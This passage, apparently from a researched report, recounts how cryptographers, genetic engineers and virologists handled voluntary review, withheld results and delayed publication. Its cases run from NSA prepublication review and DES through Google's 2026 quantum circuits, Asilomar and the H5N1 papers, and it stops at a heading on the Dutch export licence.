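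The NSF funded Adleman in December 1980 but required him to report any results that might need classification, let the foundation review them, and wait up to sixty days before publishing. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant. It was willing to show the NSA its cryptography research as a courtesy, and said it already did so whenever it sent the work to other experts for comment, but it would not accept a duty to wait. The two sides eventually agreed on different wording, and Rivest received his money in September 1981, about thirteen months after Inman's letter.

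### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman had asked an internal panel how to respond to public cryptography. It said he could do nothing, seek a new law, or ask academics and companies to cooperate voluntarily. The panel thought the damage was already too serious to do nothing. Inman then sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that touched academic freedom, so the bill had no chance and only voluntary cooperation remained.

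The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the agency. They rejected this partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. None had sought a security clearance, so they had not seen the agency's evidence. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

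In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review. The NSA would consult the professional societies on which topics to cover, then invite authors to send in manuscripts. Authors would submit a paper to the agency and to a journal at the same time, so the review need not delay publication. The agency would return the manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, deletion or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The author could still publish after losing an appeal.

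Davida was the only member of the group who dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real code systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. His experience in 1978 had given him reason to doubt that the agency would use its powers sparingly.

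By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers under the scheme, a large number for a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Some may have been submitted because MIT habitually sent its papers to the agency, so the total does not show how many authors the scheme persuaded to submit. The agency thought two of the papers had implications for national security. According to Wallerstein, everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases ended, but he does not say what the agency asked the two authors to change.

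An author who sent a paper to the NSA lost no time, kept the final decision on publication and had roughly a 96 per cent chance of hearing no objection. Submission also removed some of the legal uncertainty that Meyer's letter had created, because an author who heard no objection had much less reason to fear prosecution. The Senate committee had warned in 1978 that the vagueness of the federal rules was itself bad for research.

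The agency was less happy. Its officials worried about what they called a "blockbuster" paper, one that reported a radical breakthrough and circulated before they could react. Because journals reviewed each paper at the same time as the agency, other people already had copies. Officials also disliked the precedent set by a system that authors could ignore.

The review lasted about a decade. Inman later recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Wallerstein had listed the conditions that made it workable: a small community, an expert agency and very few troublesome papers. As banks, software firms and telephone companies took up cryptography, the community was no longer small, and many newcomers had never dealt with the NSA.

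The review probably didn't protect much. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared, which he attributed to a lack of demand, not to any success in keeping ideas secret. He also said that if he faced the choice again, he would ask how quickly researchers could get good encryption to American companies. By then he was worried about foreign theft of industrial secrets, including parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet.

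### IBM and the hidden attack

IBM kept a much more valuable secret for longer. In the early 1970s a bank asked the company to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's solution became the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government adopted it in 1977 for its own unclassified data, and banks used it widely. IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, who had been on the design team, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). By 1974 the team knew of a powerful method of breaking codes, now called differential cryptanalysis.

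DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks with a secret 56-bit key. Each block goes through sixteen rounds, each of which combines half of the block with some of the key bits and feeds the result through eight lookup tables. Because unknown key bits enter in every round, someone who tries to follow a single message through them soon loses track.

Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by following two messages at once. The attacker picks two messages that differ in a known way and has the target's machine encrypt both. DES mixes in the key by flipping message bits wherever the key has a 1. It flips the same bits in both messages, so this step doesn't change the difference between them, whatever the key is.

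The lookup tables do change the difference, but not at random. Coppersmith gives an example in which 32 pairs of inputs share the same difference. If the table spread their output differences evenly, each of the sixteen possible values would occur for two pairs, but one value occurs for eight pairs and half never occur. An attacker can use such biases to predict how a difference will probably change from round to round. When two encrypted messages differ in the predicted way, the prediction was probably right, and the attacker can work out some of the key bits.

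IBM's team chose the tables to weaken these biases and arranged the connections between rounds so that any difference would spread through many tables. Each extra table makes the attacker's prediction less likely to hold. As a result, the best published version of the attack was impractical because it required the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the design rules secret because they would have revealed the attack. Coppersmith says that the attack worked against many other ciphers, and that publishing it would have reduced America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, IBM said in 1977 that the NSA's tests of the algorithm had turned up sensitive information, and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss this publicly. The two accounts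 differ on how much IBM discovered for itself.

IBM gained the agency's technical advice and its assurance that DES had no known mathematical weakness, and the company's cipher became the federal standard. Neither account mentions a threat. But cryptographic equipment with military uses needed an export licence, and IBM, which sold computers around the world, had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who advised on those licences.

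Silence about the design rules damaged public trust in DES. At a government workshop in September 1977, experts judged the algorithm sound but complained that they could not assess it fully without those rules. Many people suspected a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit. Declassified documents that Corrigan-Gibbs describes show that the agency had also pushed for a shorter key. It wanted 48 bits, IBM had planned 64, and they settled on 56. Critics were right that the agency had weakened DES by shortening the key, but the secret part of the design made it stronger.

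The secret lasted until about 1990, when academics rediscovered the method and published it. Until then, other designers did not know they had to defend against it, so people unknowingly relied on weak ciphers for years. Researchers used the method to break versions of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The NSA had probably hoped to preserve such weaknesses, since it wanted foreign ciphers to stay breakable.

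### Xerox and AT&T

Merkle, who had stood silently on the Cornell stage in 1977, encountered the NSA again in 1989. By then he worked for Xerox in California, where he had designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, that ran quickly as ordinary software. DES worked best on special chips, so fast software ciphers could have given strong encryption to anyone with a computer. Xerox showed Merkle's paper to the NSA before publication, and the company agreed when the agency asked it not to publish. Xerox was a large government contractor and probably had more to lose from a quarrel with the agency than from shelving one paper.

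The paper came out anyway. One of its outside reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on an internet discussion group in the summer of 1989. Merkle presented the ciphers at a cryptography conference the following year, and Xerox received a patent on them in 1991. Xerox could promise only its own silence, and other people had already read the manuscript. NSA officials had predicted this kind of failure in 1982, when they complained that papers went to other readers before the agency had finished with them.

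In 1992 AT&T announced a small device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. Officials feared that if such devices became cheap and common, police and intelligence agencies would no longer be able to listen in on suspects. They offered AT&T an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a stronger cipher designed by the NSA, and AT&T changed its device to use the chip. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves.

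AT&T agreed to use the chip in its device and announced this on 16 April 1993, the same day the White House announced the Clipper programme. The company gained a large customer, because the government planned to buy thousands of the devices. It also avoided a fight with the agencies that could obstruct its exports. But AT&T had given up a product that private customers might have bought. Few of them wanted a telephone to which the government held the keys, and hardly anyone but the government bought the new one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories, showed that users could get around the key-holding feature while still using the cipher. The programme was defunct by 1996.

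### Zimmermann refuses

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, did not ask the agency about his work. In 1991 he was writing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email with methods including RSA. That year a bill in the US Senate included a statement that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could read messages when the law allowed it. Zimmermann feared that strong encryption might soon become illegal, so he finished the program quickly and gave it away that June. Friends put it on computer networks, and copies soon reached other countries.

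The prospect of a new law had helped persuade the study group to accept voluntary review, but it made Zimmermann publish sooner. Officials also had little they could take away from him, because he had no government contracts or export business and was not asking for a grant. Nobody could recall the program once it was on the networks.

In 1993 federal prosecutors began a criminal investigation into whether he had exported a weapon without a licence. Meyer had put forward the same theory in a letter sixteen years earlier. The prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court ruled on the theory. The government then began to give up its power over cryptography exports. According to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA supported looser export rules for cryptography in the late 1990s.

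### Google's hidden circuits

For the next quarter-century, cryptographers generally published their attacks in full. Google departed from this practice in March 2026, when its researchers announced a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer computing resources than earlier methods. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much internet traffic. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which an ordinary computer cannot feasibly work out from the public one. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could do so using Shor's algorithm.

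Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. That is nearly twenty times fewer than earlier estimates. A machine that had done part of the calculation in advance could find a private key in about nine minutes, less than the average time Bitcoin takes to record a transaction.

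The team published these estimates but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations that the quantum computer would carry out. Google had released such details for earlier attacks, but Babbush and colleagues argued that attackers might now be able to use them before defenders were ready. Security researchers commonly withhold the details of a software flaw, usually for a few months, so that its maker has time to fix it. Here the fix is to move every vulnerable system to new cryptography, which could take years. The team still wanted to publish the estimates, because people who think an attack is far off will delay defending against it.

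It is unclear how far the government influenced this decision. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, wrote that Google had "engaged with the U.S. government" before sharing the research, but did not name an agency or say whether officials had asked for anything. The paper's acknowledgements list academics, cryptocurrency specialists and reviewers, but no government body. Gidney (2026), a co-author of the paper, wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he had found the improvement about a year earlier and met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing", but did not say from whom. Google may have waited partly for a government review, but the public evidence fits a company decision equally well.

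Because Google withheld the circuits, outsiders could not check them, and a false claim about breaking Bitcoin could move markets. Google therefore used a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. The team wrote a program that took a secret circuit as its input, ran it on about 9,000 random test cases, checked the answers and counted the qubits and operations. The tests covered only point addition, the step that accounts for most of the attack's computation.

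The team then ran this program inside software that produces a short certificate. Anyone can use the certificate to confirm that the program ran correctly on some hidden circuit and reached the stated result. Google could not pick easy test cases, because the program generated them from the circuit, and changing the circuit would change the tests. A circuit that failed on even one case in a hundred would have had practically no chance of passing all 9,000. Shor's algorithm can tolerate occasional failures.

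The certificate is only as reliable as the program behind it. In April 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits found two serious mistakes in Google's code, which it described in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). One let a circuit perform the most resource-intensive kind of operation without the program counting it. The other let a circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum circuit cannot. The firm used both to produce a valid certificate for an impossible circuit that seemed to beat Google's and to need none of the resource-intensive operations. For about two weeks, a forged certificate would have looked the same as a genuine one. Google corrected the code, and Trail of Bits said that the scientific claims were unaffected.

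The circuits themselves stayed secret for two months. On 1 June Schrottenloher (2026), of a French research institute, published a full design and working code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The design needed about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's circuits and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer of the resource-intensive operations. He said he was following the field's usual practice of making results reproducible.

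Gidney was not surprised. Four months before the announcement, Google had published a paper on a different quantum algorithm that explained a new way to save space in multiplication, which is also the step that uses the most resources in the hidden circuits. Schrottenloher had read Google's earlier papers and combined their ideas. Gidney added that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, since they learn that it can be solved, and that criminals and spies learn whom to threaten for the answer. He concluded that researchers should publish openly. Other developers have continued to withhold details, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 after their AI models found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

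## Why did genetic engineers wait for federal guidelines, and did companies follow?

Genetic engineers paused some experiments in 1974 before any official asked them to, and they invited the government to review their work. About seven months later, federal safety rules replaced the pause. Scientists with federal grants had to follow those rules, but companies could choose whether to.

### What biologists feared

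Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes that leave sticky ends, which let them attach a frog gene, for example, to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria. A bacterium that takes up the plasmid copies the frog gene every time it multiplies. Biologists call this cloning a gene. Cloning gives them as many copies as they need and can also make bacteria produce useful proteins such as insulin.

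The usual host was *E. coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread antibiotic resistance or carry genes from tumour viruses into people.

The first warning concerned an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, proposed to his student Janet Mertz in 1970. They would splice DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects bacteria, then put the result into bacteria. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for the US bioethics commission, Mertz described the plan during a course in 1971. One of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment.

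In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) began cloning genes with plasmids. Other scientists soon wrote to ask for the plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled.

### The Berg letter

Biologists at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of recombinant DNA. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids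 or to other DNA that copies itself. The committee urged caution in experiments with ordinary animal DNA but did not ask for a halt.

The eleven signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had as much to gain from the new method as anyone. They conceded that they had little data and were acting on a potential rather than demonstrated risk. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up a committee that would study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists who agreed to wait knew roughly when the pause would be reconsidered.

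Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Cook-Deegan also found no known violation. But nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed.

### Asilomar and the federal rules

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Berg's organising committee invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, to decide whether the pause should end. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the participants agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment.

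The statement set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, scientists followed the ordinary rules of a hospital laboratory, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and treated all exhaust air and waste. For riskier experiments, they also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory and plasmids that did not easily pass to other bacteria.

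The participants still wanted to defer a few kinds of experiment, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met on 27 February, the day the conference ended, and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. Scientists had started the pause and written these rules for ending it. NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), although other federal agencies later agreed to require the same of scientists they funded.

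### Why researchers complied

The pause covered only two types of experiment, and because everyone was supposed to stop at once, scientists who waited did not expect rivals to get ahead. Leading figures in a small field had signed the letter, and other laboratories depended on them for plasmids. Cook-Deegan thinks that researchers were also sincerely worried at first. Later, as the danger came to seem more speculative, they complied because they understood that they could lose public trust if they broke the pause.

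Once the guidelines took effect, NIH could cut off funding for a project that violated them or for every project at the same institution, so universities had a strong reason to supervise their own staff. Federal agencies later used their grants in the same way to restrict research on dangerous viruses.

NIH used this power against Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had sat on the committee that developed the guidelines but called the dangers "imaginary". It suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months after an environmental group found that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. Investigators eventually concluded that he had followed the safety rules and that the problem was paperwork. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad, in breach of both the guidelines and the rules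 on human subjects. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

NIH also relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated, and by the end of 1980 scientists could do about 85 per cent of permitted experiments at the lowest containment level. *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, reports that about 97 per cent no longer needed federal registration or review. Because researchers expected the rules to loosen, they had less reason to break them.

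Scientists also feared that Congress would impose something worse. Members introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research from 1977 onwards, and NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, thought that colleagues who disliked his committee should consider what Congress might do instead. The government might already have had the power to regulate the research under the Public Health Service Act, which let the health secretary make rules to stop the spread of communicable disease. In November 1976 two environmental groups petitioned the secretary to use this power, but the department declined. Some lawyers thought it would first have to show a connection between the research and human disease. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that no existing law clearly covered all recombinant DNA research and that Congress should pass a new one.

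### The insulin race

That same month, a team at UCSF found it hard to follow the rules while racing other laboratories to clone the gene for insulin, the hormone that many diabetics must inject. The team wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid that made cloning much easier. The advisory committee provisionally approved the plasmid in mid-January 1977, but nobody was allowed to use it until NIH's director certified it.

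Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher on the team, heard the news through two telephone calls. He apparently took approval to mean permission and began cloning. On 4 February he and his colleagues learned that the plasmid was not certified. They made no new clones after that, but they continued to grow and examine the existing ones until at least 3 March. Later that month William Rutter, the head of the department, telephoned a senior NIH official informally, and they agreed that the team would destroy the clones and make no formal report. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. After NIH certified another plasmid in April, he used it to clone the gene again. The laboratory's leaders announced the success in May without mentioning the first attempt.

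*Science* revealed the breach on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the researchers claimed to have destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. In fact, they destroyed it six weeks after the February meeting. The Senate held hearings, but the university and NIH took no further action.

More details emerged in a patent lawsuit between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly. In December 1995 the trial judge found that the team had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February, had kept purified DNA from the banned experiment, and had used the results in its published paper. Rutter and his colleague Howard Goodman testified that they had destroyed all the cloned DNA, but the judge did not believe them, partly because they had written to each other in March 1977 that they would keep it. The judge ruled that the misconduct made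 the patent unenforceable, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 1997 because the choice of plasmid would not have mattered to a patent examiner.

The breach endangered nobody. Tests in May 1977 showed that pBR322 was among the safest plasmids available, and it was safer than the one Ullrich used for the second attempt. But Cook-Deegan thinks news of the breach might have led to legislation if it had come out in the spring, when Congress was considering strict bills. By the autumn the bills were losing momentum. Biologists had lobbied hard against them, many experts had come to think the risk was low, and the insulin work had shown what the research could do. The team's silence may therefore have helped to preserve the voluntary system.

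### Cambridge's moratorium

Some local governments acted without waiting for Congress. In July 1976, weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, voted for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research. Local politicians, rather than scientists, made this decision, and the city then set up a citizens' group to study the question.

The group recommended that the research proceed under the NIH guidelines and some additional restrictions. The council put these into an ordinance on 7 February 1977, ending a moratorium that had lasted about seven months. The next month, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, went to Washington to complain that the National Academy of Sciences had not invited him to its meeting on who should control the research.

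Berkeley, California, passed an ordinance requiring privately funded research to follow the NIH guidelines. Several other towns passed similar measures, and Maryland and New York passed broader state laws. Supporters of local control argued that the people most exposed to an accident should decide whether to accept the risk. Opponents replied that towns lacked the expertise to regulate the research, that companies and universities would face conflicting local rules, and that an escaped microbe could spread beyond city limits.

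### Genentech, Eli Lilly and the trade-secret problem

In most of the country, companies were free to ignore the guidelines, so a professor could do similar work under different rules depending on who paid for it. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 while he was a professor at UCSF. The following year, his university laboratory made bacteria produce somatostatin, a small hormone. The laboratory did not send NIH an agreement covering the experiment because Genentech had paid for it under a contract.

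Genentech and Lilly, a major producer of insulin, were both interested in UCSF's insulin gene. Goodman contacted both companies in March 1977, within days of learning for certain that NIH had not certified the plasmid. When someone at Lilly asked which plasmid he had used, he answered, "Can't say." His notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March include the words "Lay low. Not approved." Rutter told the Senate that commercial interests had not driven the experiments, but the judge in the patent case found that they had driven the continued use of the results. The guidelines did not bind Lilly, but it later used the university's breach of them as a defence in that case.

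Companies had several reasons to follow the guidelines anyway. A court would probably treat them as the standard of reasonable care, so a company that ignored them and injured someone would almost certainly lose a negligence suit. Companies also wanted to avoid legislation. Lilly's vice president for research, Irving Johnson, and its general counsel are among the witnesses in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). Drug makers could comply fairly cheaply because they already took similar precautions to keep their products free of contamination.

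Patents gave the government and universities some further influence. A patent office document, *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, acknowledged that no law could make privately funded laboratories comply with the guidelines. It said inventors would have their applications processed faster if they certified that they followed them. Stanford and UCSF, which obtained a patent on the basic cloning method in 1980, said they would license it cheaply to anyone who complied.

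The main obstacle was secrecy, because a company had to tell the government about its work to have it reviewed, and the public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, Whale (1977) argued that early disclosure would destroy a company's chance of a patent and that the act's exemption for trade secrets did not protect companies enough. Latker, a health department official, had a similar concern about the bills in Congress, warning in his *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* that they would affect research plans even where no federal money was involved.

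NIH tried to solve this problem in January 1980 by adding a section on voluntary compliance to the guidelines. A company could set up its own biosafety committee and register its projects with NIH. Before registering, it could ask officials whether they would have to release its records, and if so, the officials returned them. The advisory committee also discussed companies' applications in private. But the scheme let companies withhold information that reviewers might need, and the reviews lost the expertise of some committee members, who stayed away because they objected to closed meetings.

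The scheme's most demanding rules were on production. The guidelines kept Asilomar's 10-litre threshold, which is far too small for a factory, and a company needed approval from NIH's director to exceed it. The company had to show that it had thoroughly analysed the DNA and that the DNA contained no harmful sequences. Every later increase in scale needed a new approval, which many companies considered unnecessary.

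The advisory committee began these reviews in September 1979, but it had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981. At first it asked companies for details of their equipment. From September 1980 it asked only which containment level they would use, and left each company's own biosafety committee to check the factory. Advisory committee members might visit, but only to gather information. NIH could not punish a company that broke the rules.

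Several committee members disliked the arrangement. In May 1979 the committee had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support compulsory rules for everyone, but the health secretary, Joseph Califano, kept to voluntary ones. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee seemed to endorse companies' projects without having any authority over them.

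The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any company had disobeyed the guidelines, but this is only moderately reassuring because there was so little monitoring. NIH controlled the money in university laboratories, yet a science writer who spent three months in one in 1976 thought that among young researchers it was "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The office was more worried about companies that had not yet entered the field, because they would not have experienced the period when legislation seemed inevitable and would be trying to catch up with established rivals. Still, the voluntary approach lasted, and the version of the guidelines in the Federal Register (1994) kept a section on it.

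### Was the danger exaggerated?

Critics of the pause and the guidelines argue that biologists frightened the public about a risk that was never serious. Later experience supports them on the size of the risk. Most experiments had moved to the lowest level of containment by 1980, and no evidence of harm to people or the environment followed, so strict containment cannot explain the good record. The precautions also delayed some work. Two European groups gained a lead of about a year while the American rules prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus, and some drug companies had to wait while they built better facilities.

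But biologists could not have known this in 1974. The Berg letter asked for a delay so that someone could study the hazards, and the Asilomar statement anticipated that many of them might prove less serious than people suspected. Review also caught at least one real problem. NIH turned down an application after a committee member recognised that the DNA came from a species that could make a potent nerve poison, which the applicant had failed to mention. The seven-month pause seems short enough to be reasonable under that much uncertainty. The slow certification of pBR322 is harder to defend, because it delayed the use of a safer plasmid.

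Critics also objected that scientists were judging their own work. Molecular biologists defined the problem as one of laboratory safety, which left out whether anyone should eventually alter human genes. They also dominated the first advisory committee, which had no specialists in epidemiology or infectious disease. One critic complained that an early draft of the guidelines seemed "tailored to fit particular experiments" that scientists already planned.

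Defenders replied that only a few of the members worked with recombinant DNA themselves, and that nobody else understood the techniques well enough to write the rules. The government gradually broadened the committee. By September 1980 it had nine members from molecular biology and related fields, seven from other sciences, and eight from areas such as law, public policy and occupational health. The citizens of Cambridge, who had no careers at stake, also concluded that the research could continue with precautions, which lends some independent support to the scientists' judgement.

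Even after its advisory committee gained a broader membership, NIH had a conflict of interest because its job was to promote the research it was overseeing. In June 1980 its director told the committee that NIH must avoid becoming a regulator. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that another agency might be better suited to oversee the guidelines.

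## Why did virologists delay papers and experiments?

NIH faced another conflict of interest in 2011, when a board that it managed had to judge whether two studies that NIH had paid for were too dangerous to publish. Both concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo led the other. Both papers came out in full after months of delay, and flu researchers stopped related experiments for a year. No American law required them to wait, but the Dutch government decided that an export law applied to Fouchier's paper.

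### What the flu experiments showed

H5N1 began to devastate bird populations in 1997. It rarely infected people, but more than half of the confirmed patients died. The virus did not spread easily between people, and health officials wanted to know whether it could evolve to. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, an NIH panel made this question a research priority in 2006, and NIH then funded several projects, including Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, but one member recalled that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

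Both teams made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. This suggested that H5N1 might one day cause a human pandemic. Fouchier argued that scientists who knew which mutations to look for could spot a dangerous strain early and test vaccines and drugs in advance. But someone could also use the papers to recreate the viruses and release one by accident or on purpose.

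It was unclear how dangerous the new viruses were. Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid with a low ability to cause disease. Enemark notes in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017) that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died. He adds that the official death rate for natural H5N1 counts only confirmed cases, so the true rate is probably much lower. But Fouchier had made his own work sound alarming when, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he told a conference in Malta in September 2011 that part of it was "really, really stupid".

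### The request to remove details

The editors of *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to NIH, which passed it to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The panel of outside experts advises the government on biological research that others could misuse. The board had no legal power over publication. In 2005 it had reviewed two papers on the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic and recommended that journals publish them in full.

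On 12 October 2011, couriers began delivering the H5N1 manuscripts to eight board members, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the board soon joined the review, and the members spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November, they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had been uneasy about removing information, but he decided the work was too easy to repeat.

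The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and editors. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called the recommendations "non-binding". Fouchier's team disagreed with them but sent *Science* a revised version within about two weeks. One member said the team had "grudgingly agreed", according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

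The editors held the papers but did not promise to print shortened versions. Bruce Alberts of *Science* and Philip Campbell of *Nature*, which had Kawaoka's paper, said flu researchers needed the details to protect the public. Alberts later explained that his journal published in full by default because nobody had a way to get sensitive details only to the people who needed them. The government said it was working on a way to do this.

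Both laboratories depended on NIH grants, which probably made the request harder to refuse. Because of his NIH funding, Fouchier had to follow American rules as well as Dutch ones. The journals had been under political pressure since 2002, when *Science* published a paper on making poliovirus from synthetic DNA and a congressman introduced a resolution condemning it. Enemark thinks such controversies pushed editors to restrain themselves because governments might otherwise decide for them what to publish.

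### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day moratorium. They would not do research likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals, or experiment with live H5N1 viruses that already spread more easily. They defended the work as safe and important, but acknowledged the "intense public debate" and said they wanted time to find solutions.

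Unlike the genetic engineers of 1974, these virologists paused only after they had done their most worrying experiments. Their moratorium could limit follow-up work, but the new viruses and the manuscripts already existed. Pausing also put each laboratory at relatively little disadvantage because leading competitors had signed the same statement.

The researchers continued the pause after the 60 days ran out in March. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that they ended it a year after announcing it, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming work and others were close. In December 2012, NIH had shown flu researchers a draft of new funding rules, which HHS issued in February 2013.

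The rules set seven conditions for funding experiments that would make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. The first was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers this the most important, because creating a virus that would never otherwise exist adds a danger and teaches little about preventing a real pandemic. The researchers' pause had lasted long enough for the government to write a policy, though they had originally offered less time.

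### Why the board reversed itself

In February 2012, flu researchers at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva recommended full publication, after Fouchier and Kawaoka explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill ferrets. NIH asked the board to reconsider the plan to remove details.

The board met on 29 and 30 March and read revised manuscripts that explained the benefits and safety measures more fully. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. But the board could no longer recommend partial publication, only full publication or none. NIH's director, Francis Collins, had told members that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Withholding data could also damage a new international agreement under which countries shared flu samples in return for a share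 of the benefits.

The second vote is therefore weak evidence that the first was a mistake. David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had seen no new data showing that the virus was less dangerous. The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, said even some members who voted in favour were uneasy. He and several others still thought restricted access would have been best.

Some members also questioned the process. Michael Osterholm complained that the presentations were one-sided in favour of publication. Others worried about voting against NIH, which managed the board and funded some of its members' research. Michael Imperiale admitted that this had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience in voting to publish. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

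*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about seven and eight months after the board received them. Ordinary peer review would have taken some of that time. The delay gave the authors time to clarify their results and led the government to write rules for such research, but it did not keep any of the methods secret in the end.

### The Dutch export licence

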